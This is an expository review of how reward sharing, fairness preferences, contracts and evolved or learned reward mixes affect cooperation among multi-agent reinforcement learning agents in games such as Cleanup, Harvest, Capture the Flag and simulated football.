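The third world that Willis and colleagues tested has five agents and several colours of mushroom. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents. A blue one gives 3, split among the other four agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Sharing rewards slightly reduced the total reward, even though the payoffs look like a social dilemma because an agent gets 1 from eating a red mushroom but only 0.4 from eating a green one.

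To find out why, the researchers mixed cooperative and selfish policies in different proportions and recorded the reward each kind earned. In a social dilemma, the group's total reward should rise whenever one more agent cooperates. It did in Commons Harvest, although each agent always earned more by being selfish. In the mushroom world, the total was highest with one selfish agent, and individual agents generally earned more by cooperating.

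Eating a green mushroom causes more green ones to appear, and the agent that ate it gets 0.4 each time anyone eats one of those. Over an episode, this makes green the better choice even for an agent maximizing only its own reward. But the extra reward arrives many steps later, so agents that started training in a full group didn't learn to seek it and ate almost nothing but red. Agents that started alone got the full 2 from each green mushroom, and still got 1 when a second agent was present, so they learned to eat green before its immediate reward fell below that of red.

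A group can thus fail to cooperate because its members have not learned what benefits them individually. Increasing τ is the wrong remedy in that case because it adds noise to a signal the agents already struggle to learn from.

### Fairness as well as altruism

A linear mix gives a full-time cleaner a share of the others' apples but does not discourage the group from leaving all the work to it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined sharing with a preference for equal results. For two agents with positive returns, each trains on

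u = (w R_own^f + (1 − w) R_other^f)^(1/f)

where R is an agent's future return, w is the weight on its own return and f controls fairness. With f = 1 this is a linear mix. Lower values of f penalise inequality.

The Cleanup experiments used w = 0.3 and f = 0.2. With these settings, if one agent gets 10 and the other nothing, the outcome is worth 0.02 to the first and 1.7 to the second. If both get 4, it is worth 4 to each. The rule therefore favours the kind of compromise that no linear mix can select. Setting w to 0.3 also made each agent give more weight to the other's return than to its own, which goes further than full team reward, where the two count equally.

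Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all attempts to clean failed:

| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Team reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

Under both individual and team reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate in every run. In Harvest, the combined rule again gave the highest total, 0.72 per step compared with 0.58 for team reward. Changing w made a large difference, but changing f made little, probably because returns in Harvest are already fairly equal. Most of these tests used only two agents, so they don't show how well the rule works in groups as large as those Willis and colleagues studied.

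### Judging others' rewards from outside

Most of these methods require each agent to know the other agents' rewards. A simulator can supply them, but different manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to report their cars' rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested a substitute in which each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the same prediction to another agent's observations and actions, in effect estimating the reward it would have received in the other's place.

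The first test was a game called Escape Room. At least three of five agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point of reward each, so that the other two can leave through a door and gain 10 each. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The best versions of the new method reached the maximum total reward of 17, the same as agents that could see the true rewards.

In Clean Up with five agents, the estimates again worked about as well as true rewards, and better for inequity-averse agents. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. Agents stopped eating altogether when they had true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead. Mohamed and colleagues avoided this by adding each agent's expected future reward to the comparison.

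Results in Commons Harvest were weaker. The best version, which valued the others' rewards, doubled the selfish agents' total, but agents with access to true rewards did better. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended with a total of −1,935, because they almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, a single envious agent was enough to protect the apples, so the effect of envy seems to depend heavily on the experimental details.

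The method still needs a lot of information, since every agent received the observations and actions of all the others during training. In the main experiments, the agents also placed the same value on everything, so each could use its own rewards to estimate the others'. The agents still cooperated in Clean Up when two of the five valued apples at 2 instead of 1. When agents could see only part of the map, the version that only valued others' rewards kept working, but the inequity-averse version failed because an agent misjudged others' prospects from views it had not learned to interpret.

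### Who would agree to share

A designer who trains every agent can impose whatever mix works. Agents with different owners are harder to align, because each owner wants its own agent to do well. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a fixed proportion of their profits, which would give each nation less reason to overfish. But a nation might do even better by staying out of the exchange, as the non-sharers did in Belzner and colleagues' simulated markets.

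Even a deal that benefits both sides can be hard to keep. Suppose a blue coin is worth 2 to a blue agent and 1 to a yellow one. If both try to take it, each gets it half the time, so blue can expect 1 and yellow 0.5. If yellow lets blue take the coin and blue gives yellow 0.75 in return, both are better off. But once blue has the coin, it gains nothing by giving yellow the 0.75.

Voluntary gifts have this problem. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents reward one another as one of their actions, and found that this could greatly improve learning in a game about sharing a resource. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that gifts disappear at equilibrium in a game that agents play only once, because an agent always earns more by doing the same thing without the gift. The game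 therefore has the same equilibria with gifts as without them.

Gifts cannot produce cooperation in a one-off social dilemma whose only equilibrium is selfish. They can help in a stag hunt, which already has a cooperative equilibrium. Early in training, a gift reduces the risk of hunting the stag, and the agents stop giving once they have learned to hunt together. Gifts can do more in repeated games, because an agent can make its cooperation depend on receiving one.

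Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, made payments binding. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that attaches payments to particular actions, and the contract takes effect only if everyone accepts. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3, so selfish players both defect.

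If the contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5, a player facing a cooperator gets −1.5 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. A player facing a defector gets −2 by defecting and −1.5 by cooperating. Both players therefore cooperate, and both have reason to sign, since they end up with −1 instead of −2. A fixed mix would also solve this game, but each player would have to share more than a third of its reward. Under the contract, neither player pays anything as long as both cooperate.

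In Cleanup, the contracts gave an agent up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste it removed, taken equally from the other agents. In Harvest, an agent that took an apple from a sparse area gave up to 10 in reward to the others. Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents, five times each. In Cleanup and in Harvest with four or eight agents, contracts combined with a training method designed for them produced more total reward than selfish training or gifts, and at least as much as a single controller running all the agents. In Harvest with two agents, selfish training did best because the agents had enough room to avoid interfering with each other.

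Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that contracts can always lead selfish agents to the highest possible total reward if all agents see the full state of the game, the contracts are detailed enough, and only one agent may propose. That agent can take the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could add a signing fee of 1, which would leave the other player with −2, no better off than without a contract, and give the proposer 0. Limiting such payments would make contracts fairer but might reduce the total. Letting several agents propose would remove this guarantee of the highest total.

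The researchers had to write the terms of these contracts by hand, so they needed to know which actions helped or harmed the group, whereas a fixed mix needs only one number. In the experiments, the software changed the agents' rewards automatically, so no agent could break a contract it had accepted. If the agents had separate owners, those owners would need another way to enforce payment, whether they agreed on a contract or a fixed mix.

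## What heavy sharing costs: narrow roles, inequality and weaker coordination

Willis and colleagues' agents collected more when each kept some of its own reward than when each was trained on full team reward, and several other experiments have also found drawbacks to heavy sharing. These drawbacks have different causes, and each cause calls for a different remedy. The reward can give agents an incentive to do the wrong thing, or the incentives can be right but the signal too noisy to learn from. Identical agents can also all try to take the same role, with nothing to determine which of them should take another.

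### Social Value Orientation

McKee and colleagues borrowed *Social Value Orientation*, or SVO, from social psychology, where it describes how a person prefers to divide resources with others. They describe the division of rewards from agent i's point of view by a *reward angle*:

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / agent i's own reward)

The angle is 0° if agent i gets everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing while they earn something. Each agent has a target angle, θ_SVO, and trains on

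U_i = ρ_i − w |θ_SVO − θ|

where w sets the penalty for missing the target.

This differs from a linear mix because the agent's own reward always keeps its full weight, and another agent's apple can raise or lower the signal. If an agent with a target of 45° is already behind, every apple the others eat moves it further from its target. The angle also doesn't measure how much agents earn, so it is the same whether everyone in the group earns 1 or 100.

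McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches. Five agents, picked at random, played in each episode. In 12 populations per game, every agent had the same target: 0° (selfish), 45° or 90° (altruistic). In another 80 populations per game, the agents' targets varied around an average of between 15° and 75°. Some of the results were:

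| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

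An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same, and a score near 0 means one agent earned almost everything. Uniform altruists had the highest total in HarvestPatch, but their equality score was only 0.29. That is about the score a population would get if nine of its 30 agents split all the apples equally and the other 21 had none. In Cleanup, mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much reward as uniform altruists and divided that reward far more evenly.

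### Why identical altruists split into givers and takers

An agent with a target of 90° wants the others to eat. If all the agents hold back, nobody eats, so some have to take the apples, but their identical targets don't determine which ones. McKee and colleagues found that most altruists supported the group while a few specialised in eating, against their own preference. The researchers compare this to the lazy-agent problem, since some agents ignore part of the task.

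The shape of the penalty also encourages this split. Suppose the others earn 1 on average. The first unit an altruist earns moves it 45° away from its target, the second moves it only another 18°, and the next eight together move it 21°. Each unit still adds 1 to its own reward, so an altruist does best by earning either nothing or a lot. A linear mix has no such curve, so these results do not show that a high τ would divide agents as sharply.

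Narrow roles are a weakness when partners change. The specialists behaved the same way whichever agents they played with. In a population with nine takers and 21 givers, one in seven random groups of five would contain no takers, and its apples would go to waste.

Differences in agents' targets can determine which role each agent takes. In one mixed Cleanup population that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets removed more waste and more often set off for the river while they could still see apples. In a HarvestPatch population, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch unpicked and stayed further away from one another.

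### Total and median return

An apple adds the same amount to total return whichever agent eats it. Median return, the return of the middle agent, shows how well a typical agent does. One population can therefore have a higher total return than another but a lower median return.

In HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues' uniform altruistic populations had the highest total return but probably the lowest median. The reported totals and medians are consistent if the totals cover all 30 agents. In that case, the average agent earned 52 in the altruistic populations, 22 in the 45° populations and 20 in the selfish ones. Median return averaged 15.8 across all the uniform populations. The selfish and 45° populations divided their apples almost equally, so their medians must have been close to 20 and 22, which leaves a median of only about 6 for the altruistic populations.

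A designer who owns all the agents and wants only apples has no reason to care about the median. The median matters if the agents serve different people, or if each must cope with any group it joins.

Mixed populations had a higher median than uniform ones in both HarvestPatch (27.8 against 15.8) and Cleanup (14.4 against 4.2). McKee and colleagues credit this to diversity, but the populations' average targets also differed. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations in Cleanup may have done well because 75° is a better target than 90°. At 45°, where both kinds existed, the mixed populations' totals were only slightly higher. Within the mixed HarvestPatch populations, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median when the average target was high. In Cleanup, where the totals were more striking, the spread had no clear effect.

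Mohamed and colleagues also found that agents can collect a high total but divide it unequally. In Commons Harvest, agents that took account of one another's true rewards collected more apples than selfish agents, but almost all the extra apples went to a single agent. They did worse than selfish agents on Nash welfare, a measure based on the product of the agents' returns. Agents that estimated the others' rewards from their own experience divided the apples more evenly and left the poorest agent better off.

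### Training with varied partners

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a linear version of SVO, with no target:

r_i = ρ_i cos θ + (mean reward of the others) sin θ

The exchange rate is now (n − 1)/tan θ. In a group of five, an angle of 45° gives an exchange rate of 4, and full team reward corresponds to 76°. An agent at 90° goes beyond team reward because it ignores its own reward. A defender of team reward can therefore argue that McKee and colleagues' uniform altruists were the wrong test of it.

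Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with different social value orientation angles, froze their policies and then trained a selfish newcomer to play with them. They tested the newcomer with partners it had never met. In the stag hunt and in Chicken, where each player is tempted by a risk that is disastrous if both take it, the newcomer learned to adapt to its partner and generalised better than without this training. In the prisoner's dilemma, it settled on one fixed policy and generalised poorly. Varied partners seem to help most when the best response depends on the partner.

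### Sharing the catch but not the effort

Chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, with some driving the prey and others blocking its escape, and many researchers think sharing the meat is a major incentive. *Sharing is Not Needed*, a 2021 workshop paper by Zhao, Tang and colleagues, tested this idea on simulated predators that chased one prey around obstacles. One bite in five killed the prey, and only kills earned reward.

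A "selfish index" determined how the predators divided the reward. At 0 they split it equally. At higher values more of it went to those nearest the kill, in proportion to

(d_i + 1 − k)^(−index)

where d_i is predator i's distance from the kill and k is the smallest possible distance between two agents. If three predators are at distances of k, k + 1 and k + 2, they get a third each at an index of 0, and 73%, 18% and 8% at an index of 2. At the highest setting, 10,000, the predator that made the kill took everything. Every predator also lost reward in proportion to the force it used in moving, and it bore this cost alone.

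The most selfish predators did best in every comparison. Their kills rose steadily as the group grew, while those of predators that split the reward equally stayed the same or fell. A movement penalty below 0.01 per unit of force made the equal sharers almost stop moving, and once it reached 0.01 they earned nothing. Selfish predators still hunted well at the highest penalty tested.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues attribute this to free-riding. Like the delivery robot that paid for its own battery charge, a predator that shares catch rewards equally bears the whole movement penalty for joining a chase but gets only a fraction of the gain. Full team reward would avoid this incentive problem because the predators would share the movement penalty as well as the reward for the catch.

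In a second experiment, the researchers took predators that had trained selfishly for 60,000 episodes and trained them for another 60,000 with equal sharing. Their kills fell, even when movement carried no penalty. Zhao, Tang and colleagues conclude that successful coordination is not an equilibrium under shared reward. That makes sense if movement is penalised. If it isn't, any change that benefits one predator benefits all of them equally, so a fall in kills points to poor learning rather than a bad incentive.

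*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, by Tsutsui and colleagues, provides some support for that view. They trained agents for a million episodes in a similar chase with no obstacles and no penalty for moving. The predators could accelerate only 80% as fast as the prey, so a lone predator rarely caught it.

When two predators shared the reward, one chased the prey and the other blocked its escape route. The correlation between where a predator spent its time and where the prey did was 0.65 for the chaser and 0.01 for the blocker. When each predator earned reward only for its own catches, both chased, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78. Two predators that shared also succeeded much more often than expected from two lone hunters acting independently, whereas two that did not share showed no such advantage. With three predators, sharing made little difference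 to success, which Tsutsui and colleagues suggest is because three can trap the prey against the boundary without sharing.

The two studies also used different learning algorithms, and Tsutsui and colleagues rewarded every catch instead of one bite in five. So longer training may be only part of the reason sharing worked better in their experiment.

### Small teams inside a larger group

A designer can also limit how widely agents share. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) divided six Cleanup agents into equal teams, with full sharing inside each team and none between teams. The six agents earned more reward as two teams of three or three teams of two than as one team of six. As a single team, four agents usually cleaned the river and two picked apples, whereas when they were split into smaller teams, two of the six usually cleaned and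 four picked.

Radke and colleagues then combined the different levels of sharing in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022). An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights, adding up to 1, on its own reward, its team's mean and the mean of the whole group. They ran Cleanup with three pairs of agents, trying 21 sets of weights eight times each. These are four of the results:

| Weight on self | Weight on pair | Weight on whole group | Mean reward per agent |
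|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

The first two rows correspond to τ = 1 and τ = 0.8, so adding a little self-interest raised the group's reward by a third. With six agents, τ = 0.8 gives an exchange rate of 2.5. This is about the level at which Willis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in their version of the game.

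In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and two pickers ate just over 700 apples each, for a group total of around 1,400. In a typical run at τ = 0.8, two agents cleaned and four pickers ate about 600 each, for a total of around 2,400. The average gain over all the runs was smaller, so the agents in some runs probably divided the labour less efficiently.

The second arrangement scores higher than the first under full team reward, so the incentives were right, but the agents did not find it. At τ = 1, an apple adds a sixth of a point to each agent's reward no matter who eats it, so a cleaner that experiments with picking has trouble telling its own success from everyone else's. At τ = 0.8, by contrast, an apple adds 0.33 to an agent's reward if that agent eats it and 0.13 if another does. Radke and colleagues also suspect that credit assignment was the problem.

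The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. With weights of 0.4 on its own reward and 0.6 on its pair's, an agent had too little incentive to clean. Only one pair fully divided the work, and another agent that should have been cleaning also picked apples. The remedy was more sharing within the pair.

Radke and colleagues report that the best credos also produced high equality, but they measured equality after the agents had shared their rewards. Suppose four pickers eat 600 apples each and two cleaners eat none. At τ = 0.8, each picker's shared reward is 440 and each cleaner's is 320, which gives an equality score of 0.93. The score for apples eaten is 0.67. With full sharing, the score after redistribution is always 1, even if two of the six agents eat everything and the score for apples eaten is 0.33. McKee and colleagues regarded specialised roles as a failure to learn general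 skills, whereas Radke and colleagues regarded them as an efficient division of labour. Whether narrow roles matter depends on whether the group will stay together.

Sharing within teams can also make agents more generous than their incentives justify. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams*, 30 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Cooperating cost an agent 1 and gave its partner b. If agents ignored which team a partner belonged to, cooperating would benefit them only if the chance ν of meeting a team-mate satisfied

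ν(b − 1)/2 ≥ 1 − ν, or ν ≥ 2/(b + 1)

The left side of the first inequality is the agent's half of the gain from helping a team-mate, and the right side is the cost of helping outsiders. With five teams and b = 5, ν was 0.2, but it needed to be at least 0.33. The agents could also see their partner's team, so they could have helped only team-mates. They nevertheless learned to cooperate with everyone. When b was 2, they cooperated only with team-mates.

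In the credo paper, Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing made rewards less variable and that success with teammates strongly reinforced cooperation. If so, the agents cooperated with outsiders because of how they learned, and better credit assignment might remove that cooperation.

### Why a few team-mates help and many do not

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for preferring small teams. In its simplest example, agents can visit either of two places. Visiting the first brings no reward itself but makes one available at the second, much as cleaning the river makes apples grow. An agent in a team gets a share whenever a team-mate is collecting at the second place, so it has an earlier reason to visit the first than an agent on its own would. The chance of getting such a share rises with the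 size of the team.

Each agent's own influence on the shared reward shrinks at the same time. Suppose that each team-mate independently collects a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 at any moment. An agent then faces these odds:

| Team size | Chance that at least one team-mate collects | Own reward of 1, relative to the typical variation in team-mates' total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 36% | 1.8 |
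| 6 | 67% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.5 |

In the team of 30, an agent almost always receives some reward, whatever it does. Radke and colleagues use information theory to measure how much the distribution of returns after one action differs from the distribution after the agent's usual mix of actions. If the average difference is close to zero, or is almost the same for all actions, the agent has too little information to learn from. Adding team-mates can cause this even in a task that the agent could learn in a smaller team.

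*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. As the grid and the number of simulated drones grew, the success rate dropped sharply with shared reward but only slightly with individual reward. The paper attributes this gap to credit assignment. The gap was smaller when rewards were easier to obtain. Individual reward can work this well only if agents gain little by getting in each other's way, which is not the case in Harvest or Cleanup.

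### Preferences about how to do the job

An agent's individual interest may concern how it works instead of how much it earns. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compare such agents to musicians who have their own tastes but must please the same audience. Each agent trains on

α × shared reward + (1 − α) × preference reward

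The preference reward is higher when the agent behaves more like a policy it prefers, whether or not that behaviour earns the team anything. α is therefore similar to τ, except that with α the individual part of the signal is not a share of the team's results.

Suppose switching from the team's best action to another would raise an agent's preference reward by 1 and lower the shared reward by 3. The agent will keep to the team's action if 3α exceeds 1 − α, which means α must be above 0.25. More generally, if g is the gain in preference reward and l is the loss in shared reward, α must exceed g/(g + l). If every agent meets this condition for every alternative action, the best outcome for the team is an equilibrium. In this analysis, preferences can worsen the team's result or leave it unchanged, but they cannot improve it.

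In the experiments, however, the agents' preferences helped. In one task, four predators had to surround a prey on all four sides within 100 steps, and the team earned nothing for coming close. The best weights on the shared reward were 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35, so all four predators gave more weight to their preferences than to the task. They caught the prey in 17.7 steps on average, more than twice as good as the strongest baseline. In a second task, four agents each chose one note and together had to form a valid chord, which only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations did. The best weights were between 0.49 and 0.98, and the results were more than three times better than with α = 1.

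The most likely explanation is that the shared reward was too rare to teach the agents much early on, while preferences gave them something to learn from at every step. Most of the preferred policies in the predator task could already catch the prey, and the agents began by imitating them, which gave them useful knowledge that the purely task-driven agents lacked. This cannot fully explain the result, because an intermediate α beat α = 1 even when some agents preferred random moves. Durugkar and colleagues also tested whether preferences helped merely by narrowing the search for a policy, and found that they did not. They leave the gap between theory and experiment as an open question. The best weights came from a search over only about 30 trials per task, so luck may have exaggerated the improvement.

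Training could use preferences to help agents learn the task, then raise α to 1 once they can do it, much as OpenAI raised team spirit. Durugkar and colleagues kept α fixed during each run, so their results do not show whether the advantage would last after such an increase.

### Better learning from full team reward

The team's objective already favoured the better behaviour in Radke and colleagues' single team of six and in the hunt with free movement, so the natural response is to keep the objective and improve the learning. MAPPO's success on StarCraft suggests that better learning need not involve explicit credit assignment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also cites hide-and-seek agents that learned to divide the work despite sharing network parameters and a team reward.

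A designer can also use individual rewards as information without making them the objective. Individual rewards can be added up to get a team reward, but they cannot be recovered from the total. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* uses individual rewards to work out which agents an action affected, but still trains every agent to increase the team's total. Its method for estimating these effects assumes that an agent can identify the others it affects from its own observations, which is often untrue.

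Better credit assignment would not fix an unequal division of reward, because the team's total is the same whether one agent eats all the apples or everyone eats some. A designer who cares about the division has to include it in the objective, as Wei and colleagues do by combining altruism and fairness.

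## Letting training choose the mix

OpenAI's engineers chose the schedule for raising team spirit, and most other designers have also set their weights by hand. Training can set the mix instead if it runs in two loops. An *inner loop* trains agents on a reward mix, while a slower *outer loop* measures how well the trained agents perform and adjusts the mix.

### The outer goal

Let w stand for the adjustable part of the mix. It can be a single number such as τ, a list of rewards for different events, or the parameters of a neural network. The inner loop trains a policy π(w) to maximize the reward that w defines. The outer loop searches for the w with the highest J(π(w)), where J is the outer goal, such as the chance of winning a match.

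J can't depend on the mixing weights, because an outer loop that maximised the mixed reward could increase it just by multiplying every weight by ten.

In a social dilemma, J also has to measure the group's results. In the public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 2, suppose some agents have a generous mix, which makes them contribute their dollar, and the rest have a selfish mix, which makes them keep it. In any group, the keepers end with $1 more than the contributors. If the outer loop copies the mixes of the agents that earn most, the selfish mix spreads until nobody contributes and everyone ends with $1 instead of $2. If it scores each mix by the total for a group in which everyone has that mix, the generous mix scores $10 and the selfish mix $5, so the generous mix is selected.

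A match with one result per team avoids this problem, because no player can win at a team-mate's expense.

### Capture the Flag

The best-known two-level system learned to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person video game Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind trained it. Players score a capture by taking the flag from the enemy's base and carrying it to their own. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents played in teams of two on a wide variety of maps and saw only the pixels on their own screens.

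An agent takes 4,500 actions in a match, and agents that received a reward only for the result learned nothing. The game does award points along the way, and these already form a reward mix:

| Event | Points if the player does it | Points if its team-mate does it |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the enemy flag | 6 | 5 |
| Picking up the enemy flag | 1 | 0 |
| Returning the team's own flag | 1 | 0 |

For a team of two, the points for captures correspond to an exchange rate of 1.2, or τ = 0.91. The points for the other two events correspond to τ = 0, so Quake's designers had in effect chosen different levels of team spirit for different events.

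DeepMind let training choose the mix instead. Each of 30 agents had its own weights for 13 events, including those in the table, tagging, being tagged and what the opponents did with the flag. The researchers decided only which events should bring a reward and which a penalty. The size of each weight started at a random value between 0.1 and 10.

The agents then went through *population-based training*, which combines learning with evolution. In the inner loop, each agent played with and against others of similar skill and trained its network on its own weighted rewards. In the outer loop, the system regularly compared pairs of agents, using their ratings to estimate whether two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. A weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. The agent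 had to play 1,000 games before it could change again.

These changes multiply a weight, so they can never turn a reward into a penalty, and doubling a weight takes four increases. The weights still shifted considerably over 450,000 games. The reward for picking up the enemy flag was large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. Defending the home base became more common at about the same time. Following a team-mate became very common midway through training and then almost disappeared.

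To find out what each component contributed, Jaderberg and colleagues tested pairs of identical agents on a version of the game with no opponents, which the agents had not trained on:

| Training method | Rewards | Flags captured per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Quake's points | 9 |
| Population | Quake's points | 14 |
| Population | Evolved | 23 |
| Population, with a network that works at two speeds | Evolved | 37 |

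The second and third rows differ only in their rewards, so evolved rewards brought 64% more flags. Some of that gain may have come from rewarding more events, since Quake gives no points for seven of the 13. Training a population with fixed weights on all 13 would have separated this effect from that of evolving the weights. The test also left out defence. The change of network in the last row added more flags than the evolved rewards did.

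Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in a tournament that mixed humans and agents at random. Pairs of agents captured 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Synced (2019) reports ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong human players and 1050 for average ones. The rating formula adds up team-mates' ratings, so two agents should beat two strong players in about 97% of games. Two professional games testers did better after 12 hours of practice, winning 25% of their games. On one fixed map they learned to win consistently by studying the routes the agents used most.

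Fast reactions account for only part of this. The agents hit 80% of their targets and the humans 48%, and the agents responded to a newly visible opponent in less than half the time humans took. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which the agents' vision was delayed by 267 milliseconds, comparable to human reaction times. Strong players still won only 21% of games against them. Participants in the tournament also rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. These ratings fit an outer goal of winning as a team, but all the agents in the tournament had evolved rewards, so the ratings do not show how much those rewards mattered.

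### From chasing the ball to passing

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, applied the same method to simulated two-a-side football. Their 32 agents had a reward for scoring, a penalty for conceding, and two shaped rewards, one for running towards the ball and one for moving it towards the opponents' goal. Evolution adjusted the weight and discount factor of each according to match results. Because the discount factors were separate, an agent could look far ahead for goals but only a moment ahead when running to the ball.

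The agents got no reward for passing. At first, they ran to the ball and crowded around it. The weight on running towards the ball soon fell relative to the other reward weights, and the agents began to spread out. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to nothing early in training and grew again later, so the agents learned to score before they learned to defend. As the agents improved, evolution in effect raised the share of team reward, which OpenAI's engineers did by hand.

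Liu and colleagues also tested agents in a situation where passing was clearly a good idea. The player with the ball faced two opponents, and its team-mate stood free on one side or the other. In 100 attempts with the team-mate on one side, agents completed no passes after 5 billion training steps and 76 after 80 billion. With the team-mate on the other side, completed passes rose from 31 to 56. Over the same period, interceptions fell from 100 to 24 on the first side and from 90 to 27 on the second.

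These figures compare the same agent before and after extensive training. Every version with shaped rewards also had evolving weights, so the experiment does not show whether fixed weights would also have led to passing.

### Evolving altruism

Team-mates in football share a result, but agents in Cleanup and Harvest do not. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested different outer goals in these two games. Each agent trained on its individual reward plus the output of a small neural network, whose inputs were the recent rewards of all five agents in the episode. Evolution set the network's parameters, so it could in principle produce altruism, envy or indifference.

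| Reward network | Outer goal for the network | Choice of partners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Random | Total reward of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent | Agent's own return | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Agent's own return | Cooperators play with cooperators | High in both |
| One shared by all five agents | Group's return | Random | High in both |

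The networks mostly evolved to be selfish when partners were random and the outer goal was selfish, as expected from the public goods example. Grouping agents with similarly cooperative partners removed the free riders' advantage. In the public goods game, contributors who meet only each other earn $2 each, while keepers who meet only each other earn $1. But sorting agents this way requires a reliable measure of cooperation, such as the time each agent spent cleaning in the last episode.

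The shared network needed no such measure. All five agents in an episode had the same reward network, and evolution selected networks by the agents' combined return. The shared network did as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed and tuned by hand. The agents' policies still competed on individual return, so only the evolution of the reward network needed a group goal.

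The best networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, a simple network that rewarded an agent when others earned reward was enough. In Harvest, the network combined two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues suggest may have helped stop agents from taking too many apples. A mix chosen for one game would probably have worked poorly in the other.

### Learning each agent's reward by gradient

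An evolutionary method tries changes to the reward and keeps those that work. A gradient-based method instead calculates how a small change in the reward would alter the agent's next update, and how that update would affect the outer goal. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) did this for single agents and improved learning in all 15 Atari games tested and in four of five simulated control tasks.

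The 2019 paper *LIIR* extended the idea to teams that receive only a team reward. Each agent trains on

r_i = team reward + λ × learned reward of agent i

and training repeats three steps. A critic for each agent estimates the return from this combined reward. The agent's policy then takes a step towards a higher combined return. Finally, the algorithm works backwards through that step to find how each parameter of the learned reward affected the new policy, and adjusts the parameters to increase the team reward alone.

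In the parcel example, robot C works half the time, and the team delivers 2 more parcels when it does. If the algorithm added 1 to C's learned reward for working, the next policy update, with a step size of 1, would make C about 6 percentage points more likely to work. The team would then deliver about 0.125 more parcels on average, so the algorithm raises that reward. If C's work made no difference to the team, the same calculation would give zero and the learned reward would not change.

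LIIR thus produces individual rewards that serve the team's objective, much like a credit-assignment method, and it proved effective in StarCraft II battles. The designer still has to choose λ. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later paper on the same approach, describes λ as a tunable setting. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) makes team-mates compete for learned rewards in an inner loop, while an outer loop adjusts those rewards to maximise the reward from the environment. This method outperformed leading methods in StarCraft and simulated football, so competition between team-mates need not harm the team if the outer loop optimises a shared goal.

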